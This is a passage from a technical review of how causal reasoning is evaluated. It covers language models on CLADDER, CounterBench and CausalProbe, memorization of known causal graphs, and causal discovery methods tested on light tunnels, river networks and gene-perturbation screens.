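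Deleting the description of the graph would matter more if the same numbers led to opposite answers under different graphs. Take the probabilities in the watering example, but suppose that "deep roots" now means "sunny spot", and that gardeners mostly water plants in sunny spots. The overall figures are still 42% and 68%, but sun is now a common cause of watering and flowering. Among plants in the same kind of spot, watering lowers the chance of flowering by 10 points, so it reduces flowering under this graph but increases it under the original one. If the variables had invented names, nobody could choose between the two answers without the description of the graph, and a model that ignored it would be right half the time.

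In a harsher test, Clarke and colleagues deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them. They expected scores to fall to 50%, but the models stayed 11 to 21 points above that.

A sensible guesser would achieve some of this accuracy. If only the 68% for watered plants remains, the missing figure is more likely to be lower than higher, so the best guess is that watering helps. If the two probabilities were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, this strategy would be right 75% of the time. Even with every number removed, some answers follow from the graph. If X and Y both affect V and there are no other arrows, X does not affect Y, whatever the probabilities are. The score of a careful guesser who had never seen CLADDER would therefore be a better baseline than chance.

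The most troubling result is that removing a single word can make a model fail. Clarke and colleagues ran individual questions through GPT-5.2 a hundred times each, then removed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model always got one question right, but after they removed "hard" from "hard-working" it was almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time, which would not happen if it were doing a stable calculation. On questions of this kind, which ask for the overall probability of an outcome, GPT-5.2 is right 75% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it. The test appears to have used the model without reasoning, so the brittleness may mainly affect answers given that way.

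Changing a question is often more informative than deleting part of it, because the new version still has a correct answer. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence et al., 2025) translated benchmark questions into computer code, altered the code, and ran it to get the new answers. Some alterations only replaced numbers or added an irrelevant fact, while others changed the logic, for example by making one variable depend on another. On CLADDER and on questions about mathematics and programming, models from the GPT, Llama and Phi families did worse as the changes became more demanding. If a model does worse when only the numbers change, that suggests it was relying on recall, because the difficulty is about the same. Drops after changes to the logic are harder to interpret because the new question usually takes an extra step.

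### Chance-level scores on CounterBench

If a model reasons causally, it should also do well on other causal benchmarks. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions with invented variable names. The commercial models, which had scored up to 95% on CLADDER, scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, while the random forest scored 79.1%.

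There is reason to doubt these scores. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.0% on CLADDER's deterministic counterfactuals but 50.3% on CounterBench, which also asks counterfactual questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the newest commercial models and a 3-billion-parameter model not trained on CLADDER all scored about the same on CounterBench. With 1,200 questions, a guesser's score typically varies by about 1.4 points either way, and the differences among the 13 results are no larger than that. It would be surprising if models of such different ability were all guessing.

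Wrong labels in the benchmark are unlikely to explain the 50% scores on their own. If a share e of the labels were wrong, a perfect reasoner would score 1 − e, so half the labels would have to be wrong. The labels also can't be random, because then the forest could not reach 79%. A more likely explanation is that a model gives the same answer to every question, which would score 50% if the benchmark has equal numbers of yes and no. Statements of the form "A causes B" may also leave open whether B can happen without A, so the models may interpret them differently from the benchmark. Asking the commercial models for one-word answers may have lowered their scores too, since guiding a model through several steps with backtracking raises its scores on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues report only accuracies, but reading the models' full answers to a few dozen questions would probably show which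 explanations are right.

The results also fit poorly with the theory that the commercial models learned CLADDER's patterns. The four open models scored about 50% on CounterBench before training on CLADDER and between 59% and 72% after training on 4,000 examples. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns, they should have had a similar advantage. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial models apparently do not rely on the features that the forest and the trained models carried over to CounterBench.

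*The Illusion of What If* (2026), a more recent test, suggests milder weaknesses. It compares six models' free-form answers to counterfactual scenarios that require tracing consequences through several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, but no model was close to perfect, and all did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. Free-form answers cannot be checked against a generator's equations, so these scores depend more on the graders' standards.

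### Recalled graphs and fresh news

A language model can also pass a causal test by remembering the answer. Researchers often ask models to reconstruct well-known causal graphs, including the medical graphs ASIA and ALARM, from the names of the variables. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models such as GPT-4 had memorized these graphs. Each model was given a dataset's name and from none to three quarters of its content, then asked for the rest.

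The model listed the variables of ALARM with an F1 score of 1.00 from the name alone. Nobody could work out 37 variables from the word "ALARM", so this is strong evidence of memorization. Given the variables but no arrows, the model reproduced the ASIA graph perfectly and the ALARM graph with an F1 of 0.49. This is weaker evidence of memorization, at least for small graphs, because anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer could fill in some of the arrows.

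On four graphs from newer studies, including one about Alzheimer's disease and two about COVID-19, all scores in the same tests without any partial content were zero. A method that builds graphs by questioning a language model still reached an F1 of 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph, against 0.93 on ASIA. The gap may reflect memorization, but also the difficulty of the newer graph, whose five experts disagreed substantially. An arrow counted as true if at least two of them supported it. Starting the PC algorithm from the language model's graph raised the score to 0.67, so the model's background knowledge was useful even where it could not recall the answer.

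Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared familiar with fresh material on a larger scale. They collected BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024, after the training data of the models they tested had ended, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write multiple-choice questions about causes and effects from them. The resulting benchmark is called CausalProbe 2024. Its harder version adds false but plausible pairs of causes and effects:

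| Benchmark and origin of its material | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, before 2011 | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE, before 2020 | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet, written by ChatGPT | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe 2024, easier version | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe 2024, harder version | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

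Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from their training and cannot derive new knowledge as people do. All four models did worst on the fresh material, but the benchmarks differ in more than freshness. A model wrote the questions and answers, so any mistakes it made would lower every score, and the false pairs make the harder version harder for people too. Three of the four models also did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE. To isolate the effect of freshness, a researcher could have the same model write questions in the same format from articles published before and after the training data ended.

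Chi and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that language models learn to predict the next word, and the order of words in a text need not match the order of causes and effects. This explains why predicting words does not guarantee causal knowledge, but gives no reason to think it prevents models from gaining it. Mohammadpour and Franke trained small transformers to predict the next symbol, and the models approximately tracked a common cause even though its effects appeared in random order.

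### Invented worlds and longer chains

A model cannot look up causal facts about invented variables, but it can still learn the templates. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* also controls the training, by generating a causal world with simple yes-or-no rules, describing it in text, and training language models on the descriptions. The models learned the individual rules and could handle new distributions if the training text included some examples from them. But they struggled to combine rules into causal chains they had not seen, or to apply what they had learned in one kind of task to another. This suggests that they had stored separate causal facts without building a model of the whole world.

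Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, test this ability to combine effects directly. Suppose that watering affects flowering only through the roots. If watering raises the chance of deep roots by 0.6, and deep roots raise the chance of flowering by 0.5, then watering raises the chance of flowering by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A researcher can ask for all three effects and check the answers in two ways:

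| Answers for the three effects | Correct? | Consistent with one another? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 | No | Yes |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | No | No |

Researchers can check consistency even when they don't know the true effects. The check also distinguishes a model that misread one number but combined the effects correctly from one that cannot combine them.

Maasch and colleagues apply the method to average effects and to the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient, which is the share of cases where the outcome occurs with the cause and not without it. The average effect equals this probability only if the cause never prevents the outcome. In the earlier example of two populations with the same probability table, the drug's average effect is 30 percentage points in both, but the probability that the drug is necessary and sufficient is 40% in the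 first population and 30% in the second.

They tried the method on seven language models, using a single math word problem. Errors increased with the complexity of the causal paths for every model except o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. One word problem is limited evidence, but the pattern matches the gains from reasoning on CLADDER. Their program can also generate random tasks with larger graphs, so researchers can lengthen the causal chain while keeping the wording the same.

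### Three remedies

One of the three ways Clarke and colleagues propose to avoid the problem is to use a generator whose data contain only patterns that also hold in real systems. They think such a generator is unlikely unless real systems produce the data.

Another approach is to keep the generator and its data secret, as the organizers of the 2016 effect-estimation competition did. This keeps models from learning the generator's patterns, but it stops outsiders from checking the questions. The strange scores on CounterBench show why such checks matter. Secrecy is also hard to maintain with commercial models, because testing one usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

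If neither is practical, Clarke and colleagues want researchers to compare every language model with a simple model trained on the public data. On CLADDER, GPT-5.5 beats the random forest only with reasoning. The comparison is most informative when made separately for each kind of question. The forest scores 100% on collider questions, so a language model's high score there is little evidence of causal reasoning. On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest scores at chance, so a score of 94% needs another explanation.

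## Do results on generated data hold in real systems with known causes?

Data from a real system don't have a generator's artificial patterns, and in a few such systems researchers know enough about the causes to score a method against them. Methods that do well on generated data often lose their lead on these systems, and some perform worse than very simple rules.

### How sure is the ground truth?

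Juan Gamella and two co-workers built the Causal Chambers, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel in which a computer sets the inputs and records the sensors. Each device's causal graph follows from its design and well-understood physics.

The direction of a river is just as clear, although nobody controls it. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) contains river flow measurements taken every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023 at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. In its causal graph, an arrow runs from each station to the next one downstream. The researchers worked out the connections from state agencies' records, remote sensing and Wikipedia, then checked every arrow by hand.

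In a gene-perturbation screen, biologists reduce the activity of one gene in a cell and measure the activity of many others. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) turned two large screens into a benchmark with more than 200,000 perturbed cells. The experimenters targeted 622 genes in one cell line and 383 in the other. They measured the effects, but nobody knows the complete causal graph behind them.

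Sachs and co-workers measured 11 proteins, and experts supplied the causal graph. Mooij and colleagues collected the Tübingen pairs, 100 datasets with two variables each. The ground truth for each pair is which variable causes the other, and it usually rests on general knowledge.

| System | What counts as the truth | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Chambers | The design and physics of the device | Very little about the arrows |
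| German rivers | The direction of flow between stations | Rain affects many stations at once, and dams, canals and tides disturb the flow |
| Gene screens | Measured changes after a perturbation | A change may be indirect |
| Sachs proteins | A graph drawn by experts | Versions differ, and many omit feedback loops |
| Tübingen pairs | One direction per pair | Hidden common causes may also link the two variables |

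### Hidden factors in a light tunnel

Gamella and colleagues used the light tunnel as a sanity check for causal representation learning, in which a method must find the causal variables in raw measurements. A lamp at one end shines through two polarizing filters onto a camera. The computer sets the five true factors, which are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue light and the angle of each filter. A program chose their values and the causal links among them, so the test concerns only the step from factors to measurements.

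The researchers also made a simulated copy of each dataset. They trained a small neural network on other pictures from the tunnel to generate the image for any combination of settings. The copies look much like the real pictures, but the same settings always produce the same image, whereas in the real tunnel the lamp flickers and the camera adds noise.

They chose one method from each of three families:

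| Method | What it receives | Result on real data | Result on the simulated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method (Simon Buchholz and co-workers) | 10,000 images from normal operation and 10,000 from an intervention on each factor | MCC of 0.29 | MCC of 0.89 |
| Multiview method (Dingling Yao and co-workers) | Camera images and sensor readings of the same moment | Recovers the colours but not the filter angles | About the same |
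| CITRIS | Measurements over time, with a record of the interventions | Average R² of 0.09 | Average R² of 0.12 |

The contrastive method assumes that factors produce images without any randomness. Real images contain noise, which violates this assumption, and Gamella and colleagues conclude that the noise explains the failure. On real images, the method also returned a very different graph each time they restarted it. Their explanation is plausible, although the neural network's simulated images may differ from the real ones in other ways too. Adding noise to the simulated images would be a simple way to test the explanation.

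The multiview method, which looks for factors that two kinds of measurement share, found the three colours from the camera and the light sensors. The part of the method that processes images missed the filter angles, which should have been easier to find because each filter has a sensor that measures its angle almost exactly. The brightness of the picture depends on the difference between the two angles, so turning both filters by the same amount hardly changes it. The separate angles are visible only in reflections around the edge of the picture. A network of the same design could read the angles from the images when the researchers trained it with the correct answers, so the images did contain the information.

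CITRIS did very well on its inventors' teapot videos but failed in the tunnel. Real noise cannot be the main reason, since CITRIS failed almost as badly on the simulated copy of the tunnel. Gamella and colleagues omitted one step of the original procedure, though, which uses the true factors to choose among trained models. Those factors would not be available in practice. A method that works on its inventors' simulation can therefore fail on someone else's.

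### Variance along real causal orders

Variance rises strongly along the causal order in the linear datasets that researchers usually simulate. On the Sachs data, Reisach and colleagues found a varsortability, which measures this pattern, of 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. No method consistently outperformed the others on these data, whether raw or standardized.

Real time series can have strong patterns, and in opposite directions. Lohse and Wahl (2024), in *Sortability of Time Series Data*, adapted the two sortability measures to time series and got these values:

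| Data | Varsortability | R²-sortability |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated linear time series | 0.54 to 0.58 | about 0.5 |
| Imitated climate records from the 2019 competition | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.19 to 0.30 |
| Danube, extreme flows | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Three parts of the Colorado, extreme flows | 0.29 to 0.43 | 0.61 to 0.95 |
| Causal Chambers, 17 datasets | 0.78 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.46 |

Lohse and Wahl hypothesize that the Danube's variance falls downstream because a wider river dampens extreme flows. For the chambers, they hypothesize that turbulence and other noise build up along the causal order, which starts with the variables that people set.

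The chamber figures may also depend partly on the units of measurement. The light tunnel's variables include brightness settings, electrical currents and angles, so recording a sensor in different units would change the varsortability. It would not change R²-sortability, though that measure depends on whether the calculation includes each variable's own past.

These values vary, so no single level of sortability is realistic for a generator. A designer can instead cover the whole range and report scores for each part of it. Lohse and Wahl did this with simulated ten-variable time series, using 30 datasets for each of five levels of varsortability. The F1 score of DYNOTEARS rose with varsortability because it found the arrows between variables at the same time step more accurately. Varsortability had much less effect on PCMCI+, a relative of PC for time series. Someone whose variables have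 arbitrary units therefore has more reason to trust the simulated scores of PCMCI+ than those of DYNOTEARS.

Even an extreme variance pattern may not be enough to find the causal graph. On the Danube data, sorting the stations by decreasing variance and running regressions gave an F1 of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for a random order and 0.56 for PCMCI+. On one light-tunnel dataset, sorting by increasing variance gave 0.37, compared with 0.25 for a random order and 0.08 for PCMCI+.

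### Simple rules on rivers

Stein and colleagues ran well-known causal discovery methods on small groups of river stations in eastern Germany. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a true arrow above a false one, so a method that reports no arrows gets 0.50. They compared the methods with simple rules based on facts about rivers. For every pair of stations, one rule draws an arrow from the station with the lower average flow to the one with the higher. Another connects each station only to the one with the next higher average flow.

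| Method | Any five connected stations | Five stations in a chain | Five stations with a hidden common cause | Ten stations from two distant areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger regression | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| CDMI, based on neural networks | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| PCMCI, an older version of PCMCI+ | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
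| DYNOTEARS | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Arrow to the higher flow | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Arrow to the next larger river | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The higher-flow rule does well partly because it is nearly always right about direction. It draws ten arrows among five stations, and its highest possible score is 0.81, when four arrows are correct and six are false. PCMCI and DYNOTEARS scored lower than this rule on any five connected stations, even though the researchers chose each method's best settings by looking at the true graph.

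DYNOTEARS, which led on the linear data from Ferdous and Gani's toolkit, ranked at or near the bottom in most groups of river stations. The two tests use different scores, but the drop in rank is large. Its performance on the rivers also depended on the place and the weather. Around the Elbe, where the land is hillier, DYNOTEARS scored 0.79 on the full five years and 0.80 on four weeks that included a flood, but 0.60 on a nearly rainless month. Stein and colleagues suspect it needs large changes in flow to learn from.

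Simple linear regression, by contrast, was among the best methods in most groups. The two neural approaches can represent nonlinear effects but showed no advantage over linear methods. Rivers violate several of the usual assumptions. Rain falls on several stations at once, which confounds them, and water travels faster when the river is high, so the delay between two stations changes.

One of the neural methods had learned causal discovery entirely from simulated time series. It scored 0.60 to 0.65 on groups of five connected stations. After Stein and colleagues trained it further on Bavarian rivers, using the true graphs as answers, it beat the best of the other methods in half of the groups on the eastern German rivers. Training on generated data was a useful start, but the method needed real examples to compete. What it learned from them may be specific to rivers. The version that worked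 best received the flows without normalization, so it could have learned that rivers get larger downstream, as the simple rule assumes.

### Gene screens without a graph

Chevalley and colleagues had no true graph to score methods against, so they followed Gentzel and colleagues, who argue that researchers should test causal models on real data and measure how well they predict the effects of interventions. Comparing graphs counts every wrong arrow equally, whether its effect is strong or negligible. An interventional measure gives large effects more weight and doesn't require a true graph.

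The benchmark uses two such measures on cells held out from training. The first is how far suppressing gene A shifts the distribution of gene B's activity, averaged over all predicted arrows from A to B. The second is how often, among pairs of genes that the predicted graph leaves unconnected, suppressing one significantly changes the other's activity. A good method scores high on the first and low on the second.

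Here are the ranks of some of the 12 methods that Chevalley and colleagues compared in 2022:

| Method | Uses the interventions? | Rank in cell line K562 | Rank in cell line RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRNBoost, which predicts each gene from the others with decision trees | No | 1 | 2 |
| DCDI-G, a neural method related to NOTEARS | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Sorting by variance, then regression | No | 3 | 1 |
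| PC | No | 8 | 5 |
| GES | No | 5 | 11 |
| GIES, the version of GES for interventions | Yes | 7 | 12 |

Methods that use interventions usually do better on synthetic data, but here GIES did worse than GES on both cell lines. Part of the problem was that many methods could not handle all the genes at once. The researchers ran them on smaller sets and merged the results, which can leave a common cause out of the set being analyzed.

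Later methods overcame some of this. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entries in a contest the researchers organized improved significantly on the earlier baselines. *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025) found that several of the new methods improved greatly when given more perturbations. The contest entries ranked highest even with only a quarter of the perturbations.

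One of the two best, Mean Difference, draws an arrow from A to B if suppressing A changes B's average activity a lot. The first score measures nearly the same quantity. Suppose that A affects B and B affects C. Suppressing A then changes C, so Mean Difference may report an arrow from A to C, and that arrow would raise its score even though the true graph doesn't contain it. Interventional measures have this weakness because they cannot distinguish direct causes from indirect ones. But Mean Difference also did well on a second test, which used databases of known interactions between genes, so the overlap with the first score does not explain all of its success.

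Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, ran the same methods on generated and real data. They scored the methods with a version of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false arrows. On simulated networks of ten genes without measurement noise, AVICI scored 0.92, DCDI 0.90, Mean Difference 0.80, GIES 0.76 and GRNBoost2 0.53. Mean Difference did best on simulated networks of 40 genes with noise like that of real gene measurements, in which many values are falsely zero.

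On a real screen of melanoma cells, Mean Difference again tended to score highest, and the causal methods lost the lead they had on clean simulated data. The ranking changed in a similar way in the simulation, where the graph was known, so scoring errors on the real data are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Measurement noise and the number of genes probably matter too.

The methods also disagreed on the real screen. With 40 selected genes, the two most similar graphs, both from variants of DCDI, shared 28% of their combined arrows. With all 221 genes, no two graphs shared more than 4.8%. Two graphs that each contained most of the true arrows and few false ones would overlap far more, so at most one of these graphs can be close to the truth.

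### When a failure on real data misleads

A method can also fail a real-data test because the published graph is wrong. In the survey by Brouillard and colleagues, about a third of the papers with real-data tests used only the Sachs data, so a mistake in that graph would affect all of them. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* (2017), a study of other cells, found that the causal links among signalling proteins depend on the cells' biological background. So a graph compiled from earlier experiments may not fit the cells that Sachs and co-workers measured.

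Errors in a published causal graph can change how methods rank. Suppose the true graph and the published one have 20 arrows each and share 16. Scored against the published graph, a method that finds the true graph exactly gets an F1 of 2 × 16/40 = 0.80, while a language model that has memorized the published graph gets 1. Such errors may partly explain why FoundCause led on generated data but fell behind on real tables in the tests by Li and colleagues.

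The databases of gene interactions have a different gap, because they contain more links for genes that biologists have studied closely. Chevalley and colleagues warn that a predicted causal link missing from the databases is not necessarily false.

Real benchmarks are also small. On 100 unrelated pairs, a method that is right 65% of the time would typically score about five percentage points above or below that by chance. Some of the Tübingen pairs come from the same source, which increases the uncertainty. The river data contain more than 7,500 groups of five connected stations, but these groups reuse the same 651 arrows, each more than 40 times on average. A method that suits rivers in eastern Germany will do well on most of the groups and may still do badly on economic data.

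Even when the true causes are known, a method may fail because of how it was trained. Gamella and colleagues first reproduced the methods' original results on simulated data and tried many settings for each, but they could not rule out that a different network design or more data would have helped CITRIS and the multiview method.
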